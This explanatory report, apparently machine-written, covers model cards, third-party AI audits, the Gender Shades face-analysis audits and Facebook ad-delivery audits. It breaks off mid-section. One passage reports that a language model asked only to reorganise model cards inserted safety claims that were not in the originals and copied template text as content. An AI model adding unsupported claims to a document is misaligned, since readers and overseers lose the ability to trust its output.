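# Model cards, system cards and third-party audits of AI: how they work and whether they change what developers do

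## What AI documentation and AI audits are, and how they could change a developer's behaviour

AI documentation is a written record of what an AI model or product is for, how its makers built and tested it, and where it fails. An AI audit examines a model, a product or the company behind it against criteria stated in advance. In 2018, researchers proposed the model card, the first standard format for describing a trained model. Companies adopted it and later extended it to whole products. Outsiders began testing commercial systems and publishing the results, and by 2026 several governments had written some form of audit into law.

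Most people who promote AI documentation and audits want them to change what developers do. In *Assessing AI*, a survey of the field for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) observed that nearly all the stated goals of AI assessment presume that it will somehow move institutions to reduce the risks it finds. The assumptions about why an institution would do so differ dramatically and often go unstated.

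### Models, systems, developers and deployers

Suppose an AI laboratory trains a general-purpose language model. A software vendor pays for access to the model, writes instructions for scoring job applications from 0 to 100, adds an interface for recruiters and sells the result to employers as a hiring tool. A retailer buys the tool and interviews every applicant who scores above 70.

The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The system is the whole working product, which includes the model, the vendor's instructions, the filters, the interface and the cut-off. A developer builds a model or system, and a deployer puts it to use. Here, the laboratory develops the model, the vendor develops the system and the retailer deploys it. One company can hold all these roles, as a laboratory does when it uses its own model to screen its own applicants.

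Now suppose 200 men and 180 women apply, and 60 of the men (30%) and 36 of the women (20%) clear the cut-off. The gap could come from the laboratory's training text, from a vendor's instruction to mark down career breaks, or from the retailer's choice of 70 rather than 60 as the cut-off. Outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what, and so whom to ask. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands.

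It also makes the choice of what to examine contentious. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to concentrate on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because improvements there carry through to every product built on those models. They add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Bogen, by contrast, warns that measurements made on a model alone often have only a tenuous relationship with what later happens to people. Both can be right about the hiring tool, because a sound model doesn't correct a bad cut-off.

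### Documentation, evaluation, impact assessment and audit

People use these four words loosely, sometimes for the same exercise. The four differ in who does the work, what standard they measure against and what they deliver.

| Activity | Who usually does it | Against what | Output | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The developer | A template, usually voluntary | A written record | The laboratory's note on the model's intended uses and limits |
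| Evaluation | Developer, deployer or outsider | A metric or benchmark, with or without a pass mark | A measurement | The pass rates of women and men |
| Impact assessment | Developer or deployer, before use | A range of possible harms, often open-ended | A ranked list of risks and remedies | The retailer's study of who might lose interviews, and why |
| Audit | An internal or outside examiner | Fixed criteria from a law, a standard or the company's own claims | A conclusion on whether the criteria are met | A finding that the tool passes or fails the legal test |

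*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes several formats for AI documentation. Datasheets describe training data, model cards describe one model's performance and proper use, and system cards cover a product in which several models may work together.

Evaluation is the easiest of the four to illustrate with figures. The men's pass rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%, and the women's is 36 out of 180, or 20%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.67. In American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a warning sign. This calculation covers only one sense of evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) distinguishes a narrow sense, testing the model and its outputs, from a broader one that includes effects on users and society after deployment.

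Computing 0.67 does not amount to an audit as Lam, Davidovic and colleagues define one in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). They have audited hiring software, and they model their procedure on financial auditing. An audit in their sense requires public criteria precise enough to give an unambiguous answer, an auditor independent of the company, and a definite result that other people can act on. An impact assessment, by contrast, can properly end in an open list of concerns. The company may run the tests itself and submit the evidence, and the auditor then judges its quality. This is quicker and keeps the auditor from assessing its own work, though they concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping.

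The examiner's independence from the company matters as much as the method. In a first-party review, the vendor's own staff examine the tool, and in a second-party review, a contractor hired by the vendor does. For a third-party review, *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) requires an organisation with no contractual relationship to the developer. That rule would exclude ordinary financial audits, in which the client pays the accountant. Lam and colleagues therefore accept a paid auditor as independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

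A workable definition of a third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body independent of the developer and its customers. This allows for paid audits, but whether the fee erodes the auditor's independence has to be checked. Bogen considers the boundary between second- and third-party audits blurred, and suggests looking at who chooses the systems and questions, who decides what to publish, and whether the reviewer hopes for repeat business.

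### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" appears in almost every argument for these tools, usually as praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

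Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. These consequences need not be fines or come from the forum itself. An ombudsman can expose a failing agency and leave parliament to apply the pressure, and an auditor with no power to punish might similarly report to a regulator that has it. *LAAF* (2026), an adaptation for language-model products, lists five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and treats the accountability relation as broken if any is missing.

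A vendor can publish a model card without meeting that definition. It might post a page saying that it tested the tool for bias and found the results satisfactory, when no rule required the page, no particular body has to read it, nobody can demand the underlying figures, and no penalty follows if they are bad. If the vendor had to file the same page with a city agency that could request the data and impose a penalty, the relation would be complete. Publication is still useful in the first case, because a journalist who reads the page can become a forum of sorts, with bad publicity as the consequence. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* describes a chain in which information supports independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds into liability and regulation.

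Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) point out in *A relationship and not a thing* that the developer does most or all of the documenting and so chooses which features and consequences to record. A company that may be liable for dangers it knew about also has a reason not to look for them. Brundage and colleagues think more disclosure would help only up to a point, because many details about security and safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. This is their main argument for giving auditors private access.

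Metcalf and colleagues also think accountability needs more than a forum and an actor. A regulator that deals only with the companies it oversees tends to gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable, so the public needs a way to challenge the regulator too, usually through the courts. This would be hard for applicants rejected by the hiring tool. American courts generally want proof of injury to a particular person, but the harm is a pattern across 380 applications, and each applicant sees only their own rejection. Public access to assessment records would give applicants some evidence to start from.

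### Routes from scrutiny to changed conduct

The simplest way for an audit to change a product is to reveal a fault that the developer did not know about and would want to fix. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, which identified safety issues that developers then addressed. This does not show whether the companies' own staff would have found the problems soon afterwards. After an outside finding, a developer can no longer claim ignorance, but it may still not act. Bogen cites research finding that companies often fail to act on bad results from their internal evaluations, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) makes the same point about risk assessments generally.

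Buyers may also put pressure on developers. When buyers lack reliable information, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would let customers, investors and insurers tell the two apart and reward the careful one. The argument is strongest when the buyer is the one harmed by a fault. In the hiring case, the retailer buys the system but its faults harm applicants, so the retailer will care about the impact ratio roughly as much as it fears a lawsuit or a scandal.

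Scandal can change a developer's behaviour even when auditors have no formal access to its systems. The 2018 Gender Shades study compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis products across skin tone and gender. According to Bogen, the researchers credit their approach with getting three major providers to cut the disparities substantially. Much commercial auditing cannot work this way because confidentiality agreements often keep both the procedures and the results from the public, as Lam and colleagues note.

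Laws and contracts can attach consequences directly to audit findings. A regulator can bar a product that misses a threshold, a customer can require an audit in a purchase agreement, and a claimant can use the findings as evidence. A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over discriminatory housing advertisements required Meta to hire an outside reviewer to check its advertising system against agreed metrics. This approach depends on the parties agreeing on what to measure. Bogen describes a fair-lending review of the loan company Upstart that stalled because the monitor and the company could not agree on how to allow for statistical uncertainty when deciding whether a less discriminatory and equally accurate lending model existed.

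Finally, a company may change its work because it expects to be examined. Bovens observed that people and organisations often anticipate a bad judgement from those they answer to, and adjust beforehand. He gave a suggestive example from Dutch and British schools, where inspectors put their reports online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Brundage and colleagues expect AI companies to respond similarly, by investing in safeguards earlier. But expecting an audit can also lead a company to game it. A vendor that knows the auditor will compute one ratio can tune its tool to that ratio and advertise the pass. This is a form of audit-washing, in which a narrow or weak audit makes a product seem sound in ways that were never tested.

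### What would count as evidence of change

"The company changed its behaviour" can mean at least four things. Suppose an auditor reports the ratio of 0.67. The vendor might change its disclosure by adding the figure to its model card, or change the product by removing the instruction about career breaks. It might change a release decision by postponing the next version or no longer selling the tool for certain jobs. The phrase can also mean that harm fell, which here would mean fewer qualified women losing interviews.

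Any of these can change without the others. A vendor can publish a more candid card without improving the tool, or improve the tool without telling anyone. It can raise the ratio by optimising for the audit's sample while real applicants fare no better. The retailer might also abandon the tool and go back to recruiters whose judgement is worse. Disclosure is by far the easiest of the four to observe, which is one reason to be suspicious of studies that draw conclusions about conduct from counts of documents.

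If a second audit a year later finds a ratio of 0.85, the improvement could have several causes. The vendor may have acted on the first report, but it may equally have switched to a newer model because of price, responded to a competitor, or prepared for a law that was coming anyway. Auditors also tend to pick systems that look bad, and an unusually bad result is often followed by a more ordinary one. Chance alone could explain much of the change, since with 200 men and 180 women, the 95% confidence interval around the first audit's ratio of 0.67 runs from about 0.46 to 0.96.

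A comparison group helps separate the effect of an audit from changes across the whole industry. If similar unaudited vendors went from 0.70 to 0.80 over the same year, subtracting their gain of 0.10 from the audited vendor's gain of 0.18 leaves an estimated effect of 0.08. This estimate is sound only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the audit. It will be too low if the unaudited vendors read the report and fixed their own tools.

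A repeat audit checks whether the announced repair was made and has lasted. It should apply the same criteria to new test cases, since a company can prepare for cases it has already seen, and record which version of the product it examined. On its own, it provides little evidence of why the product improved.

Random assignment is the strongest design. If a regulator randomly chose 50 of 100 vendors to audit, chance would spread notoriety, size and good intentions across both groups, and a later difference larger than chance would produce could be attributed to the audit. The baseline measurement has to come before the lottery is announced, because some vendors may make improvements as soon as they hear about it.

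Only a handful of companies train frontier models, too few for researchers to learn much from a lottery of that kind. For these companies, the best available evidence will often be a series of dated records: a finding sent to the company, a later recorded decision that refers to it, and some sign, such as an earlier launch plan, of what the company would otherwise have done.

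## Model cards: the 2018 proposal and how developers have filled them in

Before 2018, developers had no standard way to report how well a trained model worked or where it failed. Any documentation they supplied rarely covered the model's intended uses or known pitfalls. Users discovered many of the faults after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face-recognition software could not detect her face, which led to the Gender Shades study. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers look for such faults themselves and publish the results alongside the model.

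The 2018 proposal drew on reporting practices in older industries. Electronics makers publish datasheets showing how a component performs under different test conditions, and American drug companies have had to report trial results by age, race and gender since 1998. A model card would give similar information in one or two pages. Its readers might be engineers choosing a model, officials regulating one, or people seeking a remedy after a model harmed them.

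### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples. One covers a small model that detects smiles in photographs. The other covers the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments by how likely readers are to find them toxic.

| Section | What the developer records | Smile detector | Toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
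| Model details | Maker, date, version, type, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018 | Jigsaw, 2017 |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people; not for reading emotions | Support for human moderators; not for fully automated moderation |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance | Age and gender; also skin type, camera and lighting, all untested | Words for sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
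| Metrics | Measures, thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates, with confidence intervals | How well scores separate toxic from harmless comments about each group |
| Evaluation data | Test data and the reason for choosing it | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos | Artificial sentences with identity words swapped in |
| Training data | The same detail, where possible | Another part of CelebA | Proprietary; comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other forums |
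| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and by combination of groups | Error rates by age and gender | Results by identity word, for two versions |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken | The faces belong to public figures | For privacy, the model ignores a commenter's history |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No data on skin type; only two genders | The test sentences cover a narrow set of comments |

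The smile detector's false discovery rate, the share of faces it labels as smiling that are not, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed a larger share of their smiles. The researchers concluded that the detector suits an app that picks happy moments out of an album better than one that must detect when somebody isn't smiling, and that more training pictures of older men might help.

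Mitchell and colleagues compared versions 1 and 5 of Perspective's toxicity classifier. Version 5 handled identity words much more evenly than version 1, which did badly on comments containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual". The card did not cause this improvement, because some users had noticed the problem and the Perspective team had corrected it before the card was written. Mitchell and colleagues suggested only that a card at every launch might help teams catch such faults sooner.

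"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card is only as accurate as its author is honest. It says that cards are unlikely to be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones any time soon, and recommends third-party audits as one complement. The template also allows for proprietary training data, in which case a developer may give only a rough breakdown of the groups in it.

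Two related proposals appeared at about the same time. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru, who also worked on the model card, and her colleagues, asked people who assemble a dataset to record why they did so, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses they recommend. Researchers at IBM proposed FactSheets for AI services, modelled on manufacturers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard. IBM researchers later developed a method for building a FactSheet from the answers that people involved at each stage of development give to questions about that stage.

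### Averages and the groups inside them

The most demanding part of the template is the quantitative analysis, where developers report results separately for each group of people or each condition. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation.

Suppose a model makes the right decision for 950 of 1,000 people, an accuracy of 95%. If 100 of the 1,000 belong to a minority for whom the model is right only 70% of the time, they receive 30 of the 50 wrong decisions. The other 900 people receive 20, so the model is right about 97.8% of the time for them. The 95% figure is correct, but a member of the minority is more than 13 times as likely as anyone else to get a wrong decision.

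Looking at one characteristic at a time can hide a gap in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company employed many women and many Black people, but the women in its offices were white and the Black workers in its factories were men. Similarly, a model tested on four groups of equal size might be 100% accurate for younger women and older men but only 90% accurate for older women and younger men. Its accuracy would then be 95% for women, men, younger people and older people, and only an intersectional analysis, which combines the characteristics, would reveal the difference.

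Finer breakdowns need more data. With 100 people in the minority above, the 95% confidence interval around its 70% runs from about 60% to 78%. With ten people, it would run from about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to be much use. Developers also have to get labels for race or gender, either by asking people or by having annotators judge from appearance, while protecting privacy.

Developers must then decide which errors matter most. The operators of a surveillance system worry most about missed targets, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend publishing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized.

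### What developers write and what they leave out

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, shows a text file from each model's repository under the label "model card". The site does not check the content before publication. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) surveyed all 74,970 models on the site as of 1 October 2022. The 32,111 models with cards (42.8%) accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections were filled in.

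| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model, which they know well and which other engineers need to know to reproduce it. Those who reported test results tended to give figures for the whole test set, largely leaving out the breakdown by group that was central to the 2018 proposal. After adjusting for the type of model, the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week.

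Popular models had more complete cards, but these were not always more informative. Among the 100 most popular models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model is not for production use or that other companies must manage the risks of deploying it. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer without describing where the model fails.

The keyword searches may have missed some results because the researchers stripped out tables first, and a match does not show that the text is accurate. But human raters reached a similar conclusion. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, rated documentation for 132 models against 22 yes-or-no questions drawn from the 2018 template. For 18 of the questions, fewer than half of the documents contained the information. Of the documents, 32% named uses to avoid, 35%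 discussed ethics or bias at all, and fewer than a tenth backed that discussion with a measurement.

The cards varied widely in quality. Nvidia's developers warned that their people detector may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on figures more than 20% hidden, and in poor light. Another company's only comment on ethics was that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data.

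Bhat and colleagues also included a comparison group of 30 models on the code-sharing site GitHub whose developers had never mentioned model cards. On average, the 50 Hugging Face cards in the sample covered about as much as the ordinary documentation files for these models, although Hugging Face promoted the format and supplied lessons on it. Calling a file a model card therefore did little to change what people wrote in it. Only one of the 50 cards discussed ethics or bias. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves, covered more, but those developers may have been following company rules or may have cared more about documentation from the start.

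More models have cards now. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of 1.86 million Hugging Face models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which covers 100 Hugging Face cards, reports more complete contents than the 2022 survey did. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics, and about 60% covered uses to avoid, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. The sample is small and the models were chosen for variety, so these figures are poor evidence of improvement since 2022.

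Even long model cards usually lack intersectional results, which show how a model performs for combinations of factors such as age and gender. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, started from the 1,000 most popular Hugging Face models and kept 48 long, original cards in English. They used a language model to sort the text under the headings of the 2018 template, with two sections added, and corrected the result by hand. Of the 48 cards, 44 had no intersectional results and 13 had nothing under ethical considerations.

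### An experiment that added cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card affects how much people use a model. They selected 42 models from the site's 5,000 most downloaded, all created in 2021 or 2022 and with either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The cards took about 40 minutes each to write and averaged just under 600 words. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 the week after. As a control group, they randomly selected 92 models from those meeting the same conditions and left their documentation unchanged.

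They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, dividing each model's figures by its own earlier average so that a few very popular models would not dominate. Then they fitted this equation:

Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂P + b₃TP

Y is a model's relative downloads, T is 1 if the model received a card and 0 if not, and P is 1 for the period after the upload and 0 for the period before. Relative downloads change by b₂ in the control group and by b₂ + b₃ in the treated group, so b₃ is the estimated effect of the card.

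In the second batch, downloads of the treated models rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the first, larger batch, downloads of the treated models rose by 2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%), compared with 2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) in the control group, so the estimated effect was about zero.

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch, but this is not very convincing. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and a holiday should have held back the control models too. With only 16 models in the second batch, a surge in a few of them for unrelated reasons could account for much of the rise. The cards may have increased downloads, but the experiment does not show by how much.

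Even a firmer result would be about users rather than developers, because downloads count how often people and automated scripts fetch a model. Somebody else wrote the cards for the 42 models, and the researchers did not check whether any of the models' developers later ran more tests or fixed a fault.

If cards do attract users, developers have a reason to write them, though perhaps not the kind of card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 established Hugging Face models with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and code. The groups differed negligibly in how often developers had entered test results in the site's standard format.

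This is only a correlation. A well-known company may attract downloads anyway and also have the staff to write long cards. Card lengths also overlap heavily between the two groups. If you pick one popular and one unpopular model at random, the popular one has the longer card only about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues did not measure limitations sections, but a developer who used their findings to seek more downloads would add usage instructions and links before adding a list of failures.

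### Prompting developers while they work

Another hope is that writing a model card helps the developers themselves, since they have to think of uses to avoid in order to list them. Mitchell and colleagues thought that working through the ethical questions was worthwhile even when it produced no precise solution.

Bhat and colleagues built and tested DocML, a tool based on this idea. It adds a panel to the notebook software in which data scientists write and run code. The panel shows the headings of a model card, explains each one when the user hovers over it, and links to good examples. If the user tries to export a card with empty sections, DocML shows a reminder. It also links passages of the card to the code they describe, so the user can check one against the other.

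All sixteen participants had shared at least one model before. The researchers told everyone about model cards and gave DocML to a randomly chosen half. Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted the notebook in three places. In the first task, which lasted about 20 minutes, they chose between two models and completed the documentation. In the second, they built a new model from the same data with different features and updated the card.

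Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics. One described the sensitive features in the model and its possible impact on two particular groups, and the other two noted that the model used race and ethnicity. Six of the DocML users read the panel's explanations. None of the eight people in the control group wrote about ethics, and they wrote mainly about performance. The DocML users were no better at catching mistakes. Each group had 24 planted contradictions to find, three per person, and the DocML users fixed nine while the control group fixed ten.

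Three people in the DocML group mentioned ethics and none in the other group did, which is suggestive but weak evidence that the tool had an effect. If it had none and three of the 16 participants would have mentioned ethics anyway, all three would be in the DocML group by chance one time in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of the three got access to DocML only at the end of the second task. Excluding that person leaves two out of seven against none out of eight. Bhat and colleagues considered a laboratory a poor place to study nudging, because telling both groups about model cards is already a nudge.

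The researchers measured what people wrote and where they directed their attention, but not whether thinking about race led anyone to build a different model. A prompt also does not guarantee a candid answer. Toma and colleagues cite interviews by Nunes and colleagues in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented.

### Cards that software writes

The hope that writing a model card will make developers reflect depends on developers writing it themselves. Even in 2022, model-building software had apparently produced 542 of the 639 environmental-impact sections that Liang and colleagues found. The text of those 542 sections matched the software's template exactly.

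The share of models with cards rose from 43% in 2022 to 67% in 2025. Much of Hugging Face consists of models that developers adapted from earlier ones. Laufer and colleagues found that an adapted model's card was, on average, about half as long as the card of the model it came from. About 30% of the adapted models' cards included the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which the researchers trace to the software packages people use to adapt models. The rise in cards may therefore partly reflect better software defaults rather than a change in developers' habits.

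Those packages fill in a fixed form, but language models can now draft the entire card. Toma and colleagues removed the cards of their 48 models and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any research papers. It produced 26 cards (54%) with no factual errors, and most of the others had one faulty section. However, a panel of other language models judged the cards, and the researchers did not manually check the errors it flagged.

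Cards drafted by language models are least complete on subjects that call for judgement. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write model cards and dataset cards from research papers alone, across 2,541 cases. On average, they filled in more than 70% of the expected fields for plain facts such as model details, but fewer than half for ethical considerations, mainly because the papers contained so little on the subject. Zhang and colleagues advise treating generated cards as drafts that need human oversight.

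When Toma and colleagues had a language model only rearrange the 48 existing cards, it added or distorted material in the ethical considerations of 15. In ten cards it copied the template's description of the section as if that were the content. In the card for the language model DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it inserted broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original. A reader would naturally take such a passage as a sign that the developer had thought about the risks, whereas a gap would at least show that something was missing.

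Newer language models will probably fabricate less, but they can't supply results for tests that nobody ran. Of the 48 cards that Gemini generated from scratch, 41 had no intersectional results, much like the human originals. Automation helps more when the software does the measuring. The tools behind those environmental sections track a model's carbon emissions during training, which few developers would calculate themselves, and software could produce error rates by group in the same way. Google has offered a free toolkit since 2020 that puts evaluation statistics into a model card, but when Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub for model cards made with it, they found only one project.

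An automatically generated card can therefore be useful to readers without making its developer think about anything. A drafting tool might still prompt some thought if it showed where information was missing. Toma and colleagues instructed their tool to write "Insufficient information" wherever the files gave no answer, and it did so for the ethics section of 15 of the 48 models' cards. A developer who sees that line can investigate, make up something plausible or publish the card as it is. The researchers did not show the drafts to the models' developers to see which they would choose.

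## Early outside audits and what the audited companies did next

A model card depends on developers testing their own products and publishing the bad results. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers and journalists ran their own tests, without the developers' help, on commercial face-analysis software, Facebook's advertising and a risk score that American courts use. They had only black-box access, meaning they could compare a system's inputs with its outputs but could not look inside it. Several face-analysis companies released better versions within months, while the risk score's vendor denied that anything was wrong with it.

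### Gender Shades and the repeat audit

Face-analysis services guess attributes such as a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of them, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++. None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on a standard test set. Two existing sets that the researchers examined would have been little help in measuring accuracy on darker faces, because 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin.

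The researchers therefore built their own set of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the populations of the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist graded each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin-cancer risk, and the researchers counted the three darkest grades as darker skin. About 271 of the portraits (21.3%) showed darker-skinned women.

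In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through each service and counted mistakes separately for each combination of sex and skin type. Overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, but Microsoft's service misclassified no lighter-skinned men and 20.8% of darker-skinned women, while IBM's misclassified 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Picture quality could have explained the difference, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore checked the South African portraits alone, which were consistent, and found the same pattern, with all of Microsoft's errors on darker-skinned women.

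IBM, Microsoft and Megvii received the paper on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. This followed a custom in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer before telling the public. The companies had about seven weeks before the *New York Times* named them on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

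Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then repeated the audit in *Actionable Auditing*. On 21 August 2018, they ran the same portraits through the three services again and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
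| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not measured | 31.4% | Not measured | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not measured | 22.5% | Not measured | 6.6% |

The number of darker-skinned women Microsoft's service misjudged fell from about 56 of 271 to about four. IBM's own test of its new version found an error rate of 3.5% for this group, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while the auditors counted every answer.

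The first audit probably contributed to these changes. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and results improved most for the group it had highlighted. It is harder to say how much of the work was already under way, but IBM's 66 days is a short time to collect new training data, retrain a commercial model and release it.

The repeat audit also reused the original portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru had not shared them with the companies, but anyone could download similar ones from the parliaments' websites, and IBM built its own replica of the test. So the companies' systems may have improved more on official portraits of politicians than on ordinary photographs. Gains at guessing sex also do not carry over to other tasks. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms, mostly on whether two photographs show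 the same person, and found that many of them wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

### What Amazon and Kairos can tell us

In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the three named companies before the first audit. They cannot serve as a control group for the audit's effect, though, because nobody had measured them in May 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women might have fallen by nearly 19 percentage points from 50%, about as much as Microsoft's, or it might have been 31% all along while its rivals improved a lot. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can draw no conclusion about how fast the two companies were improving.

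The follow-up audit included Amazon after news emerged that police forces were using its service, Rekognition, and Kairos because its chief executive had publicly engaged with Gender Shades. The two were therefore not a random sample, and Kairos already knew about the first audit, which makes it an odd example of an unaudited company. Still, Microsoft and Megvii had far lower error rates on the same faces, so Amazon and Kairos had not reached a technical limit.

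Amazon rejected the findings. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud-computing division, argued in early 2019 that the auditors had confused facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, with facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. He also said they had tested an outdated version and ignored the company's advice that police use a 99% confidence threshold. Amazon had tested an updated version itself, with similar parliamentary portraits and a million other faces, and reported no false matches at that threshold.

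Buolamwini replied that bias in one kind of face software is a reason to check the others, and that Amazon had not submitted Rekognition to NIST's tests. Amazon only advised users to set the threshold, and a sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition told the news site Gizmodo that it did not set one. Dozens of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling the service to police.

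Analysis and recognition are different tasks, as Wood said, so Amazon's test of matching could not refute a 31.4% error rate at guessing sex. The complaint that the audit tested an outdated version is stronger, because an audit of a product that changes every few months can be out of date before it is published.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Better accuracy alone would not have led to these limits on who could buy the products. Campaigners had been citing Gender Shades for two years, but the protests were the immediate cause.

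The audit is now hard to repeat on the same faces. European privacy law now protects many of the portraits, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* by the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini founded. The group has stopped distributing the portraits and has released the services' original outputs instead.

### Facebook's housing and job advertisements

The audits of Facebook began by testing how advertisers could target people. In October 2016, the news organisation ProPublica bought a housing-related advertisement and used Facebook's menus to exclude people whom Facebook classed as having an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "affinity". Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. American law forbids housing advertisements that discriminate by race, and Facebook soon promised software to detect them. In November 2017, ProPublica repeated the test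 with dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers, and Facebook approved them all.

Facebook went further in a March 2019 settlement with civil-rights groups that had sued it, agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode. It had also commissioned its own civil-rights audit.

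Taking options away from advertisers did not solve the problem, because Facebook's software also determines who sees each advertisement. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed this in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by buying job advertisements that all had the same target audience. Facebook showed the advertisements for lumber jobs to an audience that was about 90% male, and the ones for supermarket cashier jobs to an audience that was about 85% female.

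The skew comes from an auction that takes place each time there is space to show somebody an advertisement. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

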